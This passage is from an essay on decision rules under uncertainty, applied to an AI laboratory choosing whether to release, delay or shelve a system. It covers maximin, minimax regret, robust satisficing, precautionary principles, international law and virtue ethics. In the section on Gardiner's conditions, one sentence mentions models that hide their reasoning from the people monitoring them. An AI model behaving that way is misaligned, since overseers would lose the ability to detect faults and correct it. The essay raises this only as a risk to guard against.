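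The reply deals with the flight to Chicago. Airlines have long safety records, so the traveler knows the odds well, and she cares a great deal about the better job. A new kind of AI system has no such record. But the reply also requires someone to judge when the circumstances are special enough, which is hard to do without at least a rough idea of the probabilities. A laboratory that gives a hidden fault its own column has already judged the fault worth taking seriously. It could also have added a column in which thieves steal the shelved system and cause the same catastrophe. All three options would then have a worst outcome of −10,000, and maximin would no longer favor shelving.

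The same thing happens in the variant with a rival, where shelving may also end in catastrophe. All the options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to choose one over the others. The laboratory could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, and so on. This variant has six states, because each of the system's three conditions can occur with or without a rival that would cause a catastrophe if the laboratory shelved. Delaying ends in catastrophe in two of them, shelving in three and releasing in four, so the laboratory would delay. But if the table listed three separate kinds of fault that testing would miss, there would be ten states. Delaying would end in catastrophe in six of them and shelving in five, so the laboratory would shelve. This is a poor way to decide, because the choice changes with how the table lists the faults, even though the danger is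 the same.

### Minimax regret

An option's shortfall from the best available choice in a given state is called its regret. These are the regrets in the basic release example:

| | Safe | Fault that testing would find | Fault that testing would miss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 10,090 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Delay a year | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Shelve | 100 | 90 | 0 | 100 |

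Minimax regret also leads the laboratory to choose shelving, whatever the probabilities. It gives the same result as maximin here only because the possible harm is so much larger than the possible benefit.

Maximin and minimax regret disagree about launching superintelligence if the outcomes have the values in Bostrom's first calculation: 1,400 more years of life for a successful launch, none for a failed one and 40 for no launch. Under maximin, humanity never launches, because 40 years is better than none. Under minimax regret, it launches immediately, because a failed launch would lose 40 years, while not launching could forgo 1,360. It would do so even if the chance of extinction were 99%, above Bostrom's cut-off of 97%. Harsanyi complained that a very unlikely disaster could decide everything under maximin, and a very unlikely success can do so under minimax regret.

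In the variant with a rival, minimax regret does select an option, which is to delay. If the laboratory shelves a safe system and the rival then causes a catastrophe, the laboratory's regret is 10,100, because it gets −10,000 when it could have had 100. The largest regrets are 10,090 for releasing, 10,000 for delaying and 10,100 for shelving, so delaying has the smallest. Relying on this result would be unwise, because each option risks a catastrophe and their largest regrets differ by only about 1%.

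Hurwicz's rule is no better suited to the problem. It scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, and a more pessimistic decider puts more weight on the worst. In the basic example, the laboratory releases if that weight is below about 1% and otherwise shelves. It never delays, because delaying has the same worst outcome as releasing and a slightly lower best one. The rule ignores the middle column, which contains the whole benefit of a year of testing.

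### A range of probabilities

Most people know something about the probabilities. A laboratory might be unable to defend any single figure for *p*₂ but be confident that it lies between 0.1% and 2%. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected utility for every probability in the range, takes the lowest result as the option's score, and chooses the option with the highest score.

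An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 shows why somebody might want such a rule. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever color wins the prize. No single probability explains this preference, because red and black cannot both have a chance below 50% in the second urn. Maxmin expected utility explains it because, if the share of red balls could be anything from none to all, the lowest expected prize from the second urn is zero for either color.

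In the release example, delaying has an expected utility of 90 − 10,090 × *p*₂. If *p*₂ might be as high as 2%, the lowest expected utility of delaying is about −112, so the laboratory chooses to shelve. If *p*₂ is at most 0.5%, the lowest is about 40, so it chooses to delay. The rule is the same as maximizing expected utility when the range contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible probability.

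This kind of caution does not always favor stopping. Suppose that in the variant with a rival, the chance that the rival causes a catastrophe might also be as high as 2%. Shelving then scores −200 and delaying still scores −112, so the laboratory delays.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that maxmin expected utility gives the most extreme probabilities too much influence. They compare the probabilities in the range to a committee in which the most pessimistic member decides. A laboratory whose outside critic puts *p*₂ at 10% cannot give that estimate a small weight, and must either exclude it from the range or let it determine the decision. The rule also does not distinguish between two policies that score the same at the extremes of the range, even if one is much better everywhere in between.

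Other rules for using a range of probabilities permit too much or too little. Under the Liberal rule, the decider may choose any option that is best on at least one probability in the range, so a laboratory with a range of 0.1% to 2% may either delay or shelve. Under the Conservative rule, the decider may choose only an option that is best on every probability in the range, and in this case no option qualifies.

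A range can also be combined with minimax regret. Dominitz and Manski summarize Manski's earlier work on a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating her aggressively, and knows only a range for the probability that she is ill. In the simplest version, the doctor compares the midpoint of the range with the probability at which both options are equally good. For the laboratory, delaying and shelving are equally good when *p*₂ is about 0.9%. If the range runs from 0 to 1.5%, the midpoint is 0.75%, so the laboratory delays. Under maxmin expected utility it would shelve, because delaying scores −61 at the top of the range.

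### Good enough across many models

Researchers at RAND instead deal with deep uncertainty by looking for a policy that works acceptably under many different assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso call this robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011). The decision maker settles what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

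Mogensen and Thorstad describe how this worked in a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who built a computer model of people and firms choosing energy technologies. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together, measuring the regret of each policy across 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions. The tax and subsidy together did best when there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and a moderate chance that markets would depart from the textbook model. The last step in such a study is to search for cases where the favored policy fails and revise it if necessary.

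Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing it to an election in which every probability that the evidence allows is a voter. Under plurality voting, each voter names only her favorite. Suppose 60% favor a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% favor a tax alone. The mixture wins, but if it is offered in two versions, its supporters may split 30–30 and the tax will win. Under approval voting, voters can back every option they find acceptable, so supporters of the mixture can vote for both versions. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting and so protects against split votes, which is valuable because planners can divide almost any policy into versions.

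This argument works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define it by regret, which depends on the other options available, so adding an option can change which of the existing ones count as good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute threshold, especially for global catastrophes. They point out that an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

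The choice of threshold can change the decision in the release example. Suppose that *p*₁ is 1% and that the laboratory gives equal weight to every value of *p*₂ from 0 to 2%. If "good enough" means an expected utility of at least 0, shelving always passes and delaying passes in about 45% of cases, so the laboratory shelves. If it means at least 50, shelving never passes and delaying passes in about 20% of cases, so the laboratory delays. If it means at least −150, both always pass, and the laboratory must choose between them on other grounds. Robust satisficing moves much of the disagreement from the probabilities to the threshold. This may be an improvement, because the public can debate what losses it would accept more easily than it can debate *p*₂.

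Mogensen and Thorstad themselves raise a harder problem. Giving equal weight to every *p*₂ from 0 to 2% looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities, in which case the laboratory could simply put the average, 1%, into the expected utility formula. They suggest that the weights need not be probabilities, because the evidence may support the range as a whole without any value in it being the correct one. They are unsure whether this reply will persuade people, and it does not help when the decider counts states of the world instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those states is the true one. They also note that there is little evidence yet on whether robust satisficing leads to better decisions, because the effects of long-term policies take so long to appear.

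### States that only partly belong on the list

All these rules depend on which states the decider lists. Dominitz and Manski's degrees of membership let her include a doubtful state without treating it like the others. Their November 2026 paper multiplies each outcome by the membership of its state and tests whether the familiar rules still give sensible choices. One test is that a state with zero membership should make no difference. Another is that if the decider chooses an option that would be best in some state, taking that state more seriously should not make her switch to one that would be worse there.

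Weighted versions of expected utility and minimax regret pass, but weighted maximin can fail. In the release example, suppose that the first two columns have full membership and the last has a membership of 0 because the laboratory has ruled out a fault that testing would miss. The weighted outcomes of delaying are then 90, 90 and 0 × −10,000 = 0. The lowest is 0, the same as for shelving, so the two options tie. Without the last column, delaying would win by 90 to 0.

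Weighted minimax regret gives more useful results. If the first two columns have full membership, the largest regret from shelving is still 100. The largest regret from delaying is 10,000 times the membership of the last column, or 10 if that is larger. The laboratory therefore delays if this membership is below 1%. This is close to the cut-off of about 0.9% for *p*₂ under expected utility, because both rules weigh a benefit of about 100 against a harm of 10,000. One can reasonably ask what a membership of 1% means if it is not a probability. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision-makers can supply such numbers and find them useful.

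The residual state, "none of the above", can also change the choice. Suppose the last column has a membership of 0.5%, so the laboratory delays. The laboratory then adds a residual state in which delaying could be up to 10,000 units worse than shelving but never better. If the residual state has a membership above 1%, the laboratory shelves. Dominitz and Manski use this reasoning to explain precaution when surprises are mostly unpleasant and affect only one of the options. They apply it to earlier studies in which Manski and others used minimax regret with six climate models. Those studies were too optimistic if the real climate could turn out worse than in all six models. An AI laboratory with a rival has a harder choice, because shelving could also bring unpleasant surprises.

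### Caution about outcomes and caution about ignorance

To see what kind of caution each rule involves, suppose the laboratory learned that *p*₂ was exactly 0.1% and *p*₁ exactly 1%. It would still shelve under maximin, because that rule is cautious about bad outcomes however much the decider knows. It would also shelve under minimax regret, which guards against large mistakes in either direction, including missed benefits. It would delay under maxmin expected utility, because the probabilities would no longer have a range with a pessimistic end. That rule is cautious about ignorance and adds no extra caution about harm. Robust satisficing is also a response to ignorance, but a threshold that rules out catastrophic losses makes it cautious about outcomes too.

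Expected utility can also include caution about outcomes through the shape of the utility function, as in Jones's model. But someone who maximizes it still treats a guessed probability of 1% the same as a measured one.

The difference affects what a laboratory should do with its research budget. If it follows maxmin expected utility, a study that lowers the highest credible value of *p*₂ from 2% to 0.5% changes its decision from shelving to delaying. If it follows maximin, the same study has no value, because only proof that the fault is impossible would change the decision.

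## The precautionary principle and its application to AI

Maximin requires proof of safety, whereas regulators have often refused to act until someone proved that a danger was real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the link, and by the time scientists had established it, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. Cases like this are one of the main reasons people began to call for a precautionary principle.

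### Four parts that can vary

Nearly every version of the principle has the same structure: if a threat is serious enough and there is enough evidence for it, somebody should take protective action. Some versions only permit this action, while others require it. The two best-known wordings are the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, and the Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998.

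| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, chosen after looking at all the alternatives |
| How binding | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action | Measures should be taken, and whoever proposes the activity has the burden of proof |

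Under a rule like Rio's, a laboratory could refuse to delay its system because delay cost too much, but not because nobody had proved the system faulty. Under Wingspread, it would have to take some precaution and also show that the system was safe. Wingspread also covers less serious threats, so it would apply to a chatbot that sometimes gave bad medical advice. A rule limited to serious or irreversible damage might not.

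Defenders of the precautionary principle usually take the burden of proof to mean that a developer must show safety to an agreed standard, though critics often assume it requires certainty, which nobody can provide. How demanding the burden is depends on the standard chosen. The laboratory in the release example can release its system after a delay if passing a year of tests is enough, but it can never do so if it must rule out every fault that testing would miss.

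How much evidence is needed depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse. Scientists try hard to avoid false alarms, because a false result in the textbooks misleads later research, but a regulator may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Toxicologists, for example, usually divide the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. An AI laboratory could add a similar margin by assuming that its model can do more than the tests have shown.

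Versions of the precautionary principle also differ in the action they require. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel contrasts two of them. Under one, society bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Under the other, people switch to a feasible alternative, but only if there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm.

### Gardiner's conditions

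In 2006, Stephen Gardiner proposed a version of the precautionary principle meant to identify when the worst case should determine a decision. He adopted Rawls's three conditions for using maximin and added a fourth, that the outcomes must be realistic. His everyday example is someone who insures her house, giving up a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she could not bear.

The first condition, a lack of reliable probabilities, applies more to *p*₂ than to *p*₁. A laboratory may know how often its testers find faults, but the faults they missed in earlier, weaker systems are a poor guide to what they will miss in current ones.

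People disagree most about the second condition, that the decider cares little about further gains. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. On this reading, a laboratory could value the benefits of AI highly and still refuse to risk a catastrophe to get them. This helps more when the benefits are profits or convenience than when they include medicines, because people would also die without those medicines.

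The laboratory's decision meets the third condition, that every option other than shelving could end unacceptably. In the variant with a rival, however, shelving could also end unacceptably. Maximin then can't guarantee an acceptable outcome, so Gardiner's argument for using it no longer applies.

The fourth condition is meant to exclude fanciful fears. Hopster notes that the philosopher Henry Shue calls it the "anti-paranoia requirement". A threat can be realistic without being probable. David Resnik, who defends a similar version of the principle, judges whether a threat is realistic by looking for scientific arguments such as precedent, analogy and a coherent explanation. By that standard, a fault that testing would miss is realistic, because Mills's sources describe models that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. It is harder to say whether such a fault could lead to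 the end of humanity, and AI researchers disagree.

Steel objects instead that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has almost no downside and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every rule favors it. Suppose a safe system were worth only 5 units in the release example, and 4.5 after a year's delay. Delaying would have an expected utility of about −5.5, so expected utility, minimax regret and maximin would all favor shelving the system. At the original value of 100, expected utility favors delay and the other two still favor shelving. Gardiner hoped to start from clear cases and work outwards, but cases in which all the rules agree don't help us decide which rule to follow when they disagree.

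It is also unclear whether maximin is the cautious rule. Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water (−5), but less than the death of the lake would (−12). Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake, the lake would recover without it, or the lake will die either way. The worst outcome is treating a lake that still dies (−17), so people following maximin would leave it alone. Under minimax regret they would treat it, because their largest possible regret is 5 if they do and 7 if they don't. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer to interpret the principle as minimax regret. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, rejects the search for a single rule and instead describes a handful of precautionary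 practices from navigation.

### Steel's tripod

Steel's own version has three parts. The most basic is a constraint on decision rules, which is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. This excludes any method of setting a limit on arsenic in drinking water that would stall whenever the science was unsettled, but it does not determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

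Next comes what he calls the tripod, which consists of a knowledge condition, a harm condition and a recommended precaution. Steel leaves all three open, to suit the case. The last part is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. Other writers had left this vague, so he gives it two tests:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it.
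- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the first test, the less costly is better.

Steel applies the first test to preemptive war, using the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. A government might argue for war as a precaution against a future attack. But war is itself a grave threat, and if every version of the precautionary principle that supports war also counts against it, the principle cannot justify war.

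To apply the principle, a decision-maker first chooses a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. She then picks the least demanding knowledge condition that still leads to consistent recommendations. Steel's tests do not determine the safety target, which is a value judgment.

### The release example under three versions

The weak version of the precautionary principle applies the Rio Declaration's rule to AI. The strong version bans any option that might lead to a catastrophe. Under the proportionate version, the laboratory might aim to keep the chance of catastrophe below 0.5%.

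| | Basic example | With a rival (*r* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Any option, but lack of proof is no argument against delay | The same |
| Proportionate | Delay | Delay |
| Strong | Shelve | No option allowed |

The weak version leaves all three options open to the laboratory. Delay looks like a cost-effective measure, because it gives up 10 units to remove a 1% chance of losing 10,000, so the laboratory would need a better reason to release immediately than the absence of proof of harm.

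Under the proportionate version, the laboratory can't release the system immediately, because the chance of catastrophe would be 1.1%. Delaying reduces the chance to 0.1% and shelving reduces it to zero. Both meet the target, but delaying gives up less. Only the strong version requires the laboratory to shelve the system, since even after a year of testing it might have a fault that the tests missed.

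The proportionate version would also lead to shelving if the target were below 0.1%, or if the laboratory kept the original target but gave its outside critic enough weight to raise *p*₂ to 1.09%.

This version also treats benefits differently from expected utility. Suppose a safe system were worth 10,000 units if released now and 9,000 if released after a year. Immediate release would have an expected utility of 9,780 and delay one of 8,981, so a laboratory maximizing expected utility would release now. A laboratory following the proportionate version would delay unless it counted the lost benefits as a serious harm in their own right, because under that version benefits matter only in choosing among options that meet the target.

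### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the principle. He takes the strong version to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, no matter how speculative the evidence or how high the cost. But every course of action, including regulation, carries some such risk, so anyone who followed the principle could neither act nor refrain from acting.

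Defenders reply that this is a caricature. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious harm, and in many historical cases the danger of doing nothing was far greater than the danger of regulating. This reply is fair for asbestos but weaker for AI, because in the variant with a rival both acting and holding back risk catastrophe, and the strong version does rule out all three options.

Adding a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a risk is ignored, would not solve the problem. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the probability of harm from the precaution is also above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05%, for instance, the 0.1% chance of catastrophe from delaying and the 1% chance from shelving would both count.

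The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs help resistant bacteria spread. Steel sees no good reason to ignore resistant bacteria when deciding whether to prescribe the drugs. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory has no good reason to ignore its rival when deciding whether to take a precaution.

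Some defenders argue instead that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that a government that imposes a regulation is also acting, so it can cause harm too. His answer applies less easily to a laboratory, which is choosing between acting and holding back. The laboratory's options are therefore not symmetrical, and it has a reason to hold back that a government considering a ban does not have, although that reason may be too weak if the rival is likely to cause a catastrophe.

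Steel's consistency test is the most convincing answer. With *r* at 1%, shelving misses the 0.5% target and delaying meets it, so the proportionate version still gives a single recommendation. With *r* still at 1% and *p*₂ at 2%, every option would miss the target. The laboratory would then need a looser target, say 1.5%, and would shelve, because shelving carries a 1% risk and delaying a 2% risk. The advice would be consistent again, but only because the laboratory had accepted more risk. That seems to reflect a bad situation more than a defect in the principle.

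Sunstein also argues that the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before taking precautions. The history of regulation suggests otherwise, since people have repeatedly used the lack of final proof to argue against acting on early warnings. Steel's rule about rules also has some force, since it counts against relying on cost-benefit analysis when nobody can supply the probabilities that the analysis needs.

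### Is it inconsistent with rational choice?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable conditions on choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument and rejects it. Peterson calls outcomes fatal if they are bad enough to call for precaution. He thinks every defender of the principle must accept the following requirement. If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and the chance is not negligible and is sufficiently higher for one option, the decider should prefer the other.

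Peterson combines the precautionary principle with three conditions. First, preferences must form a complete and consistent ranking. Second, the decision-maker must not prefer an option that does no better than another in any state. Third, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome must always be able to exactly balance a worse mix of ordinary outcomes, which Peterson calls the Archimedean condition. He proves that nobody can satisfy the principle and all three conditions at once.

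Peterson's precautionary requirement conflicts with the Archimedean condition. For example, a gamble has four results, +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a 25% chance. A second gamble has the same results, with chances of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. The best and worst results are both less likely in the second gamble, and the two changes cancel out. If only −10 is fatal, the gambles are equally good by the Archimedean condition, but the second is better by Peterson's requirement because its chance of a fatal result is 15% instead of 25%.

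One of Boyer-Kassem's three replies limits the theorem without refuting it. The theorem assumes that the decider can list every possible outcome, but many people think precaution matters most when she can't. For example, nobody had listed the destruction of the ozone layer among the possible effects of refrigerants.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's requirement is a poor statement of precaution, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant that a repair team could fix in two ways. Suppose the first has a 3% chance of killing the team, from one cause, and the second has five separate possible causes of death, each with a 1% chance. A cautious person would choose the first, because its total risk is 3% rather than 5%. Under Peterson's requirement, they should choose the second, because 1% is less than 3%. The criticism is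 sound, but Peterson could repair the requirement by adding up the chances of death for each option, and the conflict in the four-result gamble would remain.

The remaining reply, from Boyer-Kassem, therefore matters most. He says that the Archimedean condition denies what defenders of precaution believe, that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for a greater chance of disaster. He is right that they can reject the condition without contradicting themselves. But a laboratory that held this belief would have to shelve its system in the basic example even if a safe one were worth 100 million units, unless it regarded a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as negligible. A defender who finds that excessive can keep the Archimedean condition and drop Peterson's requirement. The proportionate version already departs from the requirement, since it lets the laboratory delay when shelving would be safer.

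Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintained that he could answer every objection. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, was not persuaded. Their dispute is about the principle as a rule for choosing between options. Peterson accepts that it might still guide what people believe, or restrict which decision rules they use, as the first part of Steel's version does.

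Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a way to be cautious and still count the costs. She gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, and good outcomes less. In one of her examples, the decider starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement on it by the square of its probability. For delaying in the release example this gives

−10,000 + 0.999² × 10,090 ≈ 69.8

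compared with 79.9 under ordinary expected utility. The laboratory still delays, but it would now switch to shelving once *p*₂ passed about 0.45%, half the earlier limit. Unlike a laboratory following maximin, it would accept more risk for a larger benefit.

Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how much extra weight they give to bad outcomes. In her view, someone deciding for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Buchak is writing about climate policy, but an AI laboratory also makes decisions for people it has never asked. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) makes the related argument that caution about bad outcomes is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a lack of probabilities. If so, the principle would still matter even if researchers measured *p*₂ exactly.

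### An international duty to regulate AI?

The law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use the precautionary principle in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* to argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. They compare this uncertainty with that of the 1991 climate negotiations, when scientists were less sure than they are now that people were warming the planet. Vanuatu's ambassador, speaking for small island states, said then that these states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

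One argument for applying the precautionary principle to AI begins with the claim that the principle belongs to general international law and covers more than the environment. Treaties on climate, the oceans and biodiversity contain it, and European Union courts apply it to public health. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general principle, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. The argument therefore both describes current law and proposes how it should develop.

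The second step is that the principle obliges states to act. Druzin and colleagues rely partly on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 linked precaution to a state's duty of care over seabed mining. The duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Other lawyers think the principle only justifies action that a state chooses to take. Even that reading would help a government defend restrictions on AI if trading partners challenged them. In a case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a country may base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

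The professors also want developers to bear the burden of proof, since developers know most about their own systems. They admit that this reading of the principle does not have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. They add that no AI product should reach the market until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood". In the release example, this requirement amounts to the strong version of the principle, because nobody fully understands a system that may have a fault that testing would miss.

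The last step relies on the right to life. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but states must protect people, including those in other countries, from dangers that companies create. In a 1998 policing case, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people before this duty applied. It has since applied the duty more widely to dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. The United Nations Human Rights Committee has endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life, though in a passage about the environment. In a 2022 case against Australia, it considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, but found no breach of the right to life.

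This step is the most useful of the three to campaigners, because courts and committees already exist to hear such complaints. The duty is milder than one might expect from the talk of extinction. For dangerous activities, it has required rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take. A state could probably meet the duty by applying something close to the proportionate version of the precautionary principle.

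### Critics and official texts

Critics of precautionary AI policy think it sacrifices large and fairly certain benefits to guard against speculative harms. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators should put off rules aimed at existential risk until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warn that precaution would slow innovation, economic growth and social progress. When California considered a bill on catastrophic AI risk, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress complained that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

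The point about benefits is serious because the strong version of the precautionary principle ignores them. The advice to wait for more knowledge is much weaker. The wording of the Rio Declaration rules it out, and it depends on regulators still being able to act after they learn how dangerous the system is.

Some of these critics cite Sunstein, but his support for their position is doubtful, because he accepts what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases he recommends a large margin of safety and asks regulators to achieve it as cheaply as they can, a requirement close to Steel's efficiency test. His principle also faces the same difficulty as Gardiner's version when a rival might cause the catastrophe instead.

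The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" and requires a way to halt high-risk systems safely, though Druzin and colleagues object that it does not directly address extinction. The Council of Europe's AI convention, also from 2024, requires each member to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban. The convention's stated reasons for this are human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

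In January 2025 the Trump administration sided with the critics, revoking AI policies that it described as "barriers to American AI innovation" and citing American leadership in AI as a reason. This is a version of the worry about a rival, which a precautionary regulator could take into account. But under Steel's consistency test, it would count against safety rules only if losing the lead threatened a harm as serious as the one the rules were meant to prevent, and the evidence for that threat was at least as good.

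## How humility, courage and prudence guide decisions about risk

Using any decision rule takes judgment. A person must estimate *p*₂ to maximize expected utility, and must set a safety target to apply Steel's precautionary principle. The rules give her little help in doing either well. Virtue ethicists think that making these judgments well depends largely on her character, so they begin by asking what makes someone good at choosing.

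### Character, the mean and practical wisdom

Most virtue ethicists start from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC). For Aristotle, a virtue is a settled state of character that affects what a person feels and chooses. People become brave by doing brave things, much as they become builders by building, and they become cowardly or rash through practice too. If he is right, a laboratory that rushes one release gets its staff a little more used to rushing, and this effect will not appear in a decision table for that release alone.

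Each virtue of character lies between two faults, one of excess and one of deficiency. Aristotle calls this the mean, but it is not a halfway point. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer will not automatically prescribe six, because six would be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Athanassoulis and Ross similarly argue that running into the lion enclosure at a zoo to impress one's friends is rash, but standing one's ground against a lion while one's children escape is courageous. A laboratory therefore cannot argue that delaying a system must be the virtuous choice just because delay falls between releasing the system and shelving it.

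Aristotle also thinks that some acts, such as murder, have no mean, so there is no right time or way to commit them. Anyone who put gambling with all human life in this category would not need to deliberate about the release example, since shelving is the only option that avoids the gamble.

Finding the mean takes practical wisdom. Aristotle admits that telling someone to follow the right rule is like telling a patient to take whatever medicine a doctor would prescribe, and philosophers still dispute whether virtue ethics offers more guidance than that. He does say that a practically wise person is good at deliberating about what makes a whole life go well, not just about her health or strength, and at recognizing particular things for what they are. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy.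 This kind of knowledge comes from experience, which is why Aristotle thinks young people can be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise.

His emphasis on experience makes his ideas awkward to apply to AI. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and long experience with weaker systems might be misleading.

Good deliberation also needs a good aim. Aristotle does not think a clever but wicked person deliberates well, even if he calculates correctly and gets what he wanted. Aristotle repeats the common advice to deliberate slowly and then carry out the decision quickly.

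*Making decisions in a risky world* compares Aristotle's kind of deliberation with expected utility. Calculating expected utility works well for someone deciding whether to turn off her heating during a winter holiday. She would save $800, and a 1% chance of $12,000 in damage from frozen pipes costs her only $120 on average, so she should turn it off. The calculation is less useful to a shopkeeper who could make more money by selling Chinese copies to customers who expect Armani suits. He refuses because he owes them honesty, without working out what that honesty is worth. A defender of expected utility could reach the same answer by giving the deception a large negative value, but the shopkeeper would have to see that it was wrong before he could choose that value.

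### What makes a risk reasonable

Athanassoulis and Ross build their account of risk on these ideas. They set aside dangers that people merely face, such as heavy rain, and consider those that people take, such as building on a flood plain. Someone is in what they call the circumstances of risk when five things are true:

1. She is considering an act.
2. She does not fully control the outcome, and several outcomes are possible.
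3. She can roughly estimate how likely each outcome is.
4. Some of the outcomes are desirable and others undesirable, for her or for other people.
5. The possible good gives her enough reason to put less weight on the possible harm.

She takes the risk when she acts, as a gambler does when placing a bet. She can't control the result after that, but Athanassoulis and Ross hold her responsible for the choice. The fifth condition makes her reasons part of the risk from the start. A gambler who bets on a 1% chance of winning shows how much she values the prize.

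They then ask who decides, who may suffer and who may gain. It can be hard to identify who may suffer. A surgeon knows which patient she might harm, but a company that knowingly sells a faulty product may know only that 1% of buyers will encounter the fault, not which ones. Some harms build up slowly, like those from passive smoking, and others fall on people not yet born, as when a factory dumps waste in a river. An AI catastrophe could harm people in all of these ways. A developer may feel less responsible for victims she cannot name, but on this account she has still chosen to expose them to the risk.

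The careful lorry driver and the man who plays Russian roulette with someone else's life show what else matters. Athanassoulis and Ross, who borrow these cases from the philosophers Bernard Williams and Judith Jarvis Thomson, find three reasons why people blame only the roulette player. Each suggests a question for an AI laboratory:

- **Complicity or consent.** Road users arrange their homes and jobs around driving, so they are partly complicit in its dangers. Do the people whom the laboratory exposes know what might happen, and have they had any say?
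- **Good reasons.** Lorries bring fresh vegetables to the shops, while the roulette player wants excitement. Does the laboratory want to release its system to help patients or to win customers?
- **Fair sharing.** Do the people who would profit from the system face the same danger as everyone else, and does everyone else get a share of the benefit?

Complicity is a weak form of consent. The child hit by the lorry agreed to nothing, so Athanassoulis and Ross have to say that she shared in the knowledge of the danger, perhaps through her parents. No one can opt out of a world with lorries, either. The driver may be excused mainly because he serviced his vehicle, drove carefully and obeyed traffic laws that rest on a century of experience with accidents. A laboratory could obey every existing rule about AI and still lack this excuse, because those rules don't rest on comparable experience.

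Athanassoulis and Ross also offer some cautious generalizations. Other people's claim to concern and respect is a strong reason not to endanger them, though a weaker one if they would probably consent. People should be more reluctant to risk severe and lasting harm than minor, brief harm, even when the severe harm is improbable. The decider is usually more to blame for a likely harm than an unlikely one, because she should have expected it. A risk is harder to justify when there are safer ways to achieve the same good.

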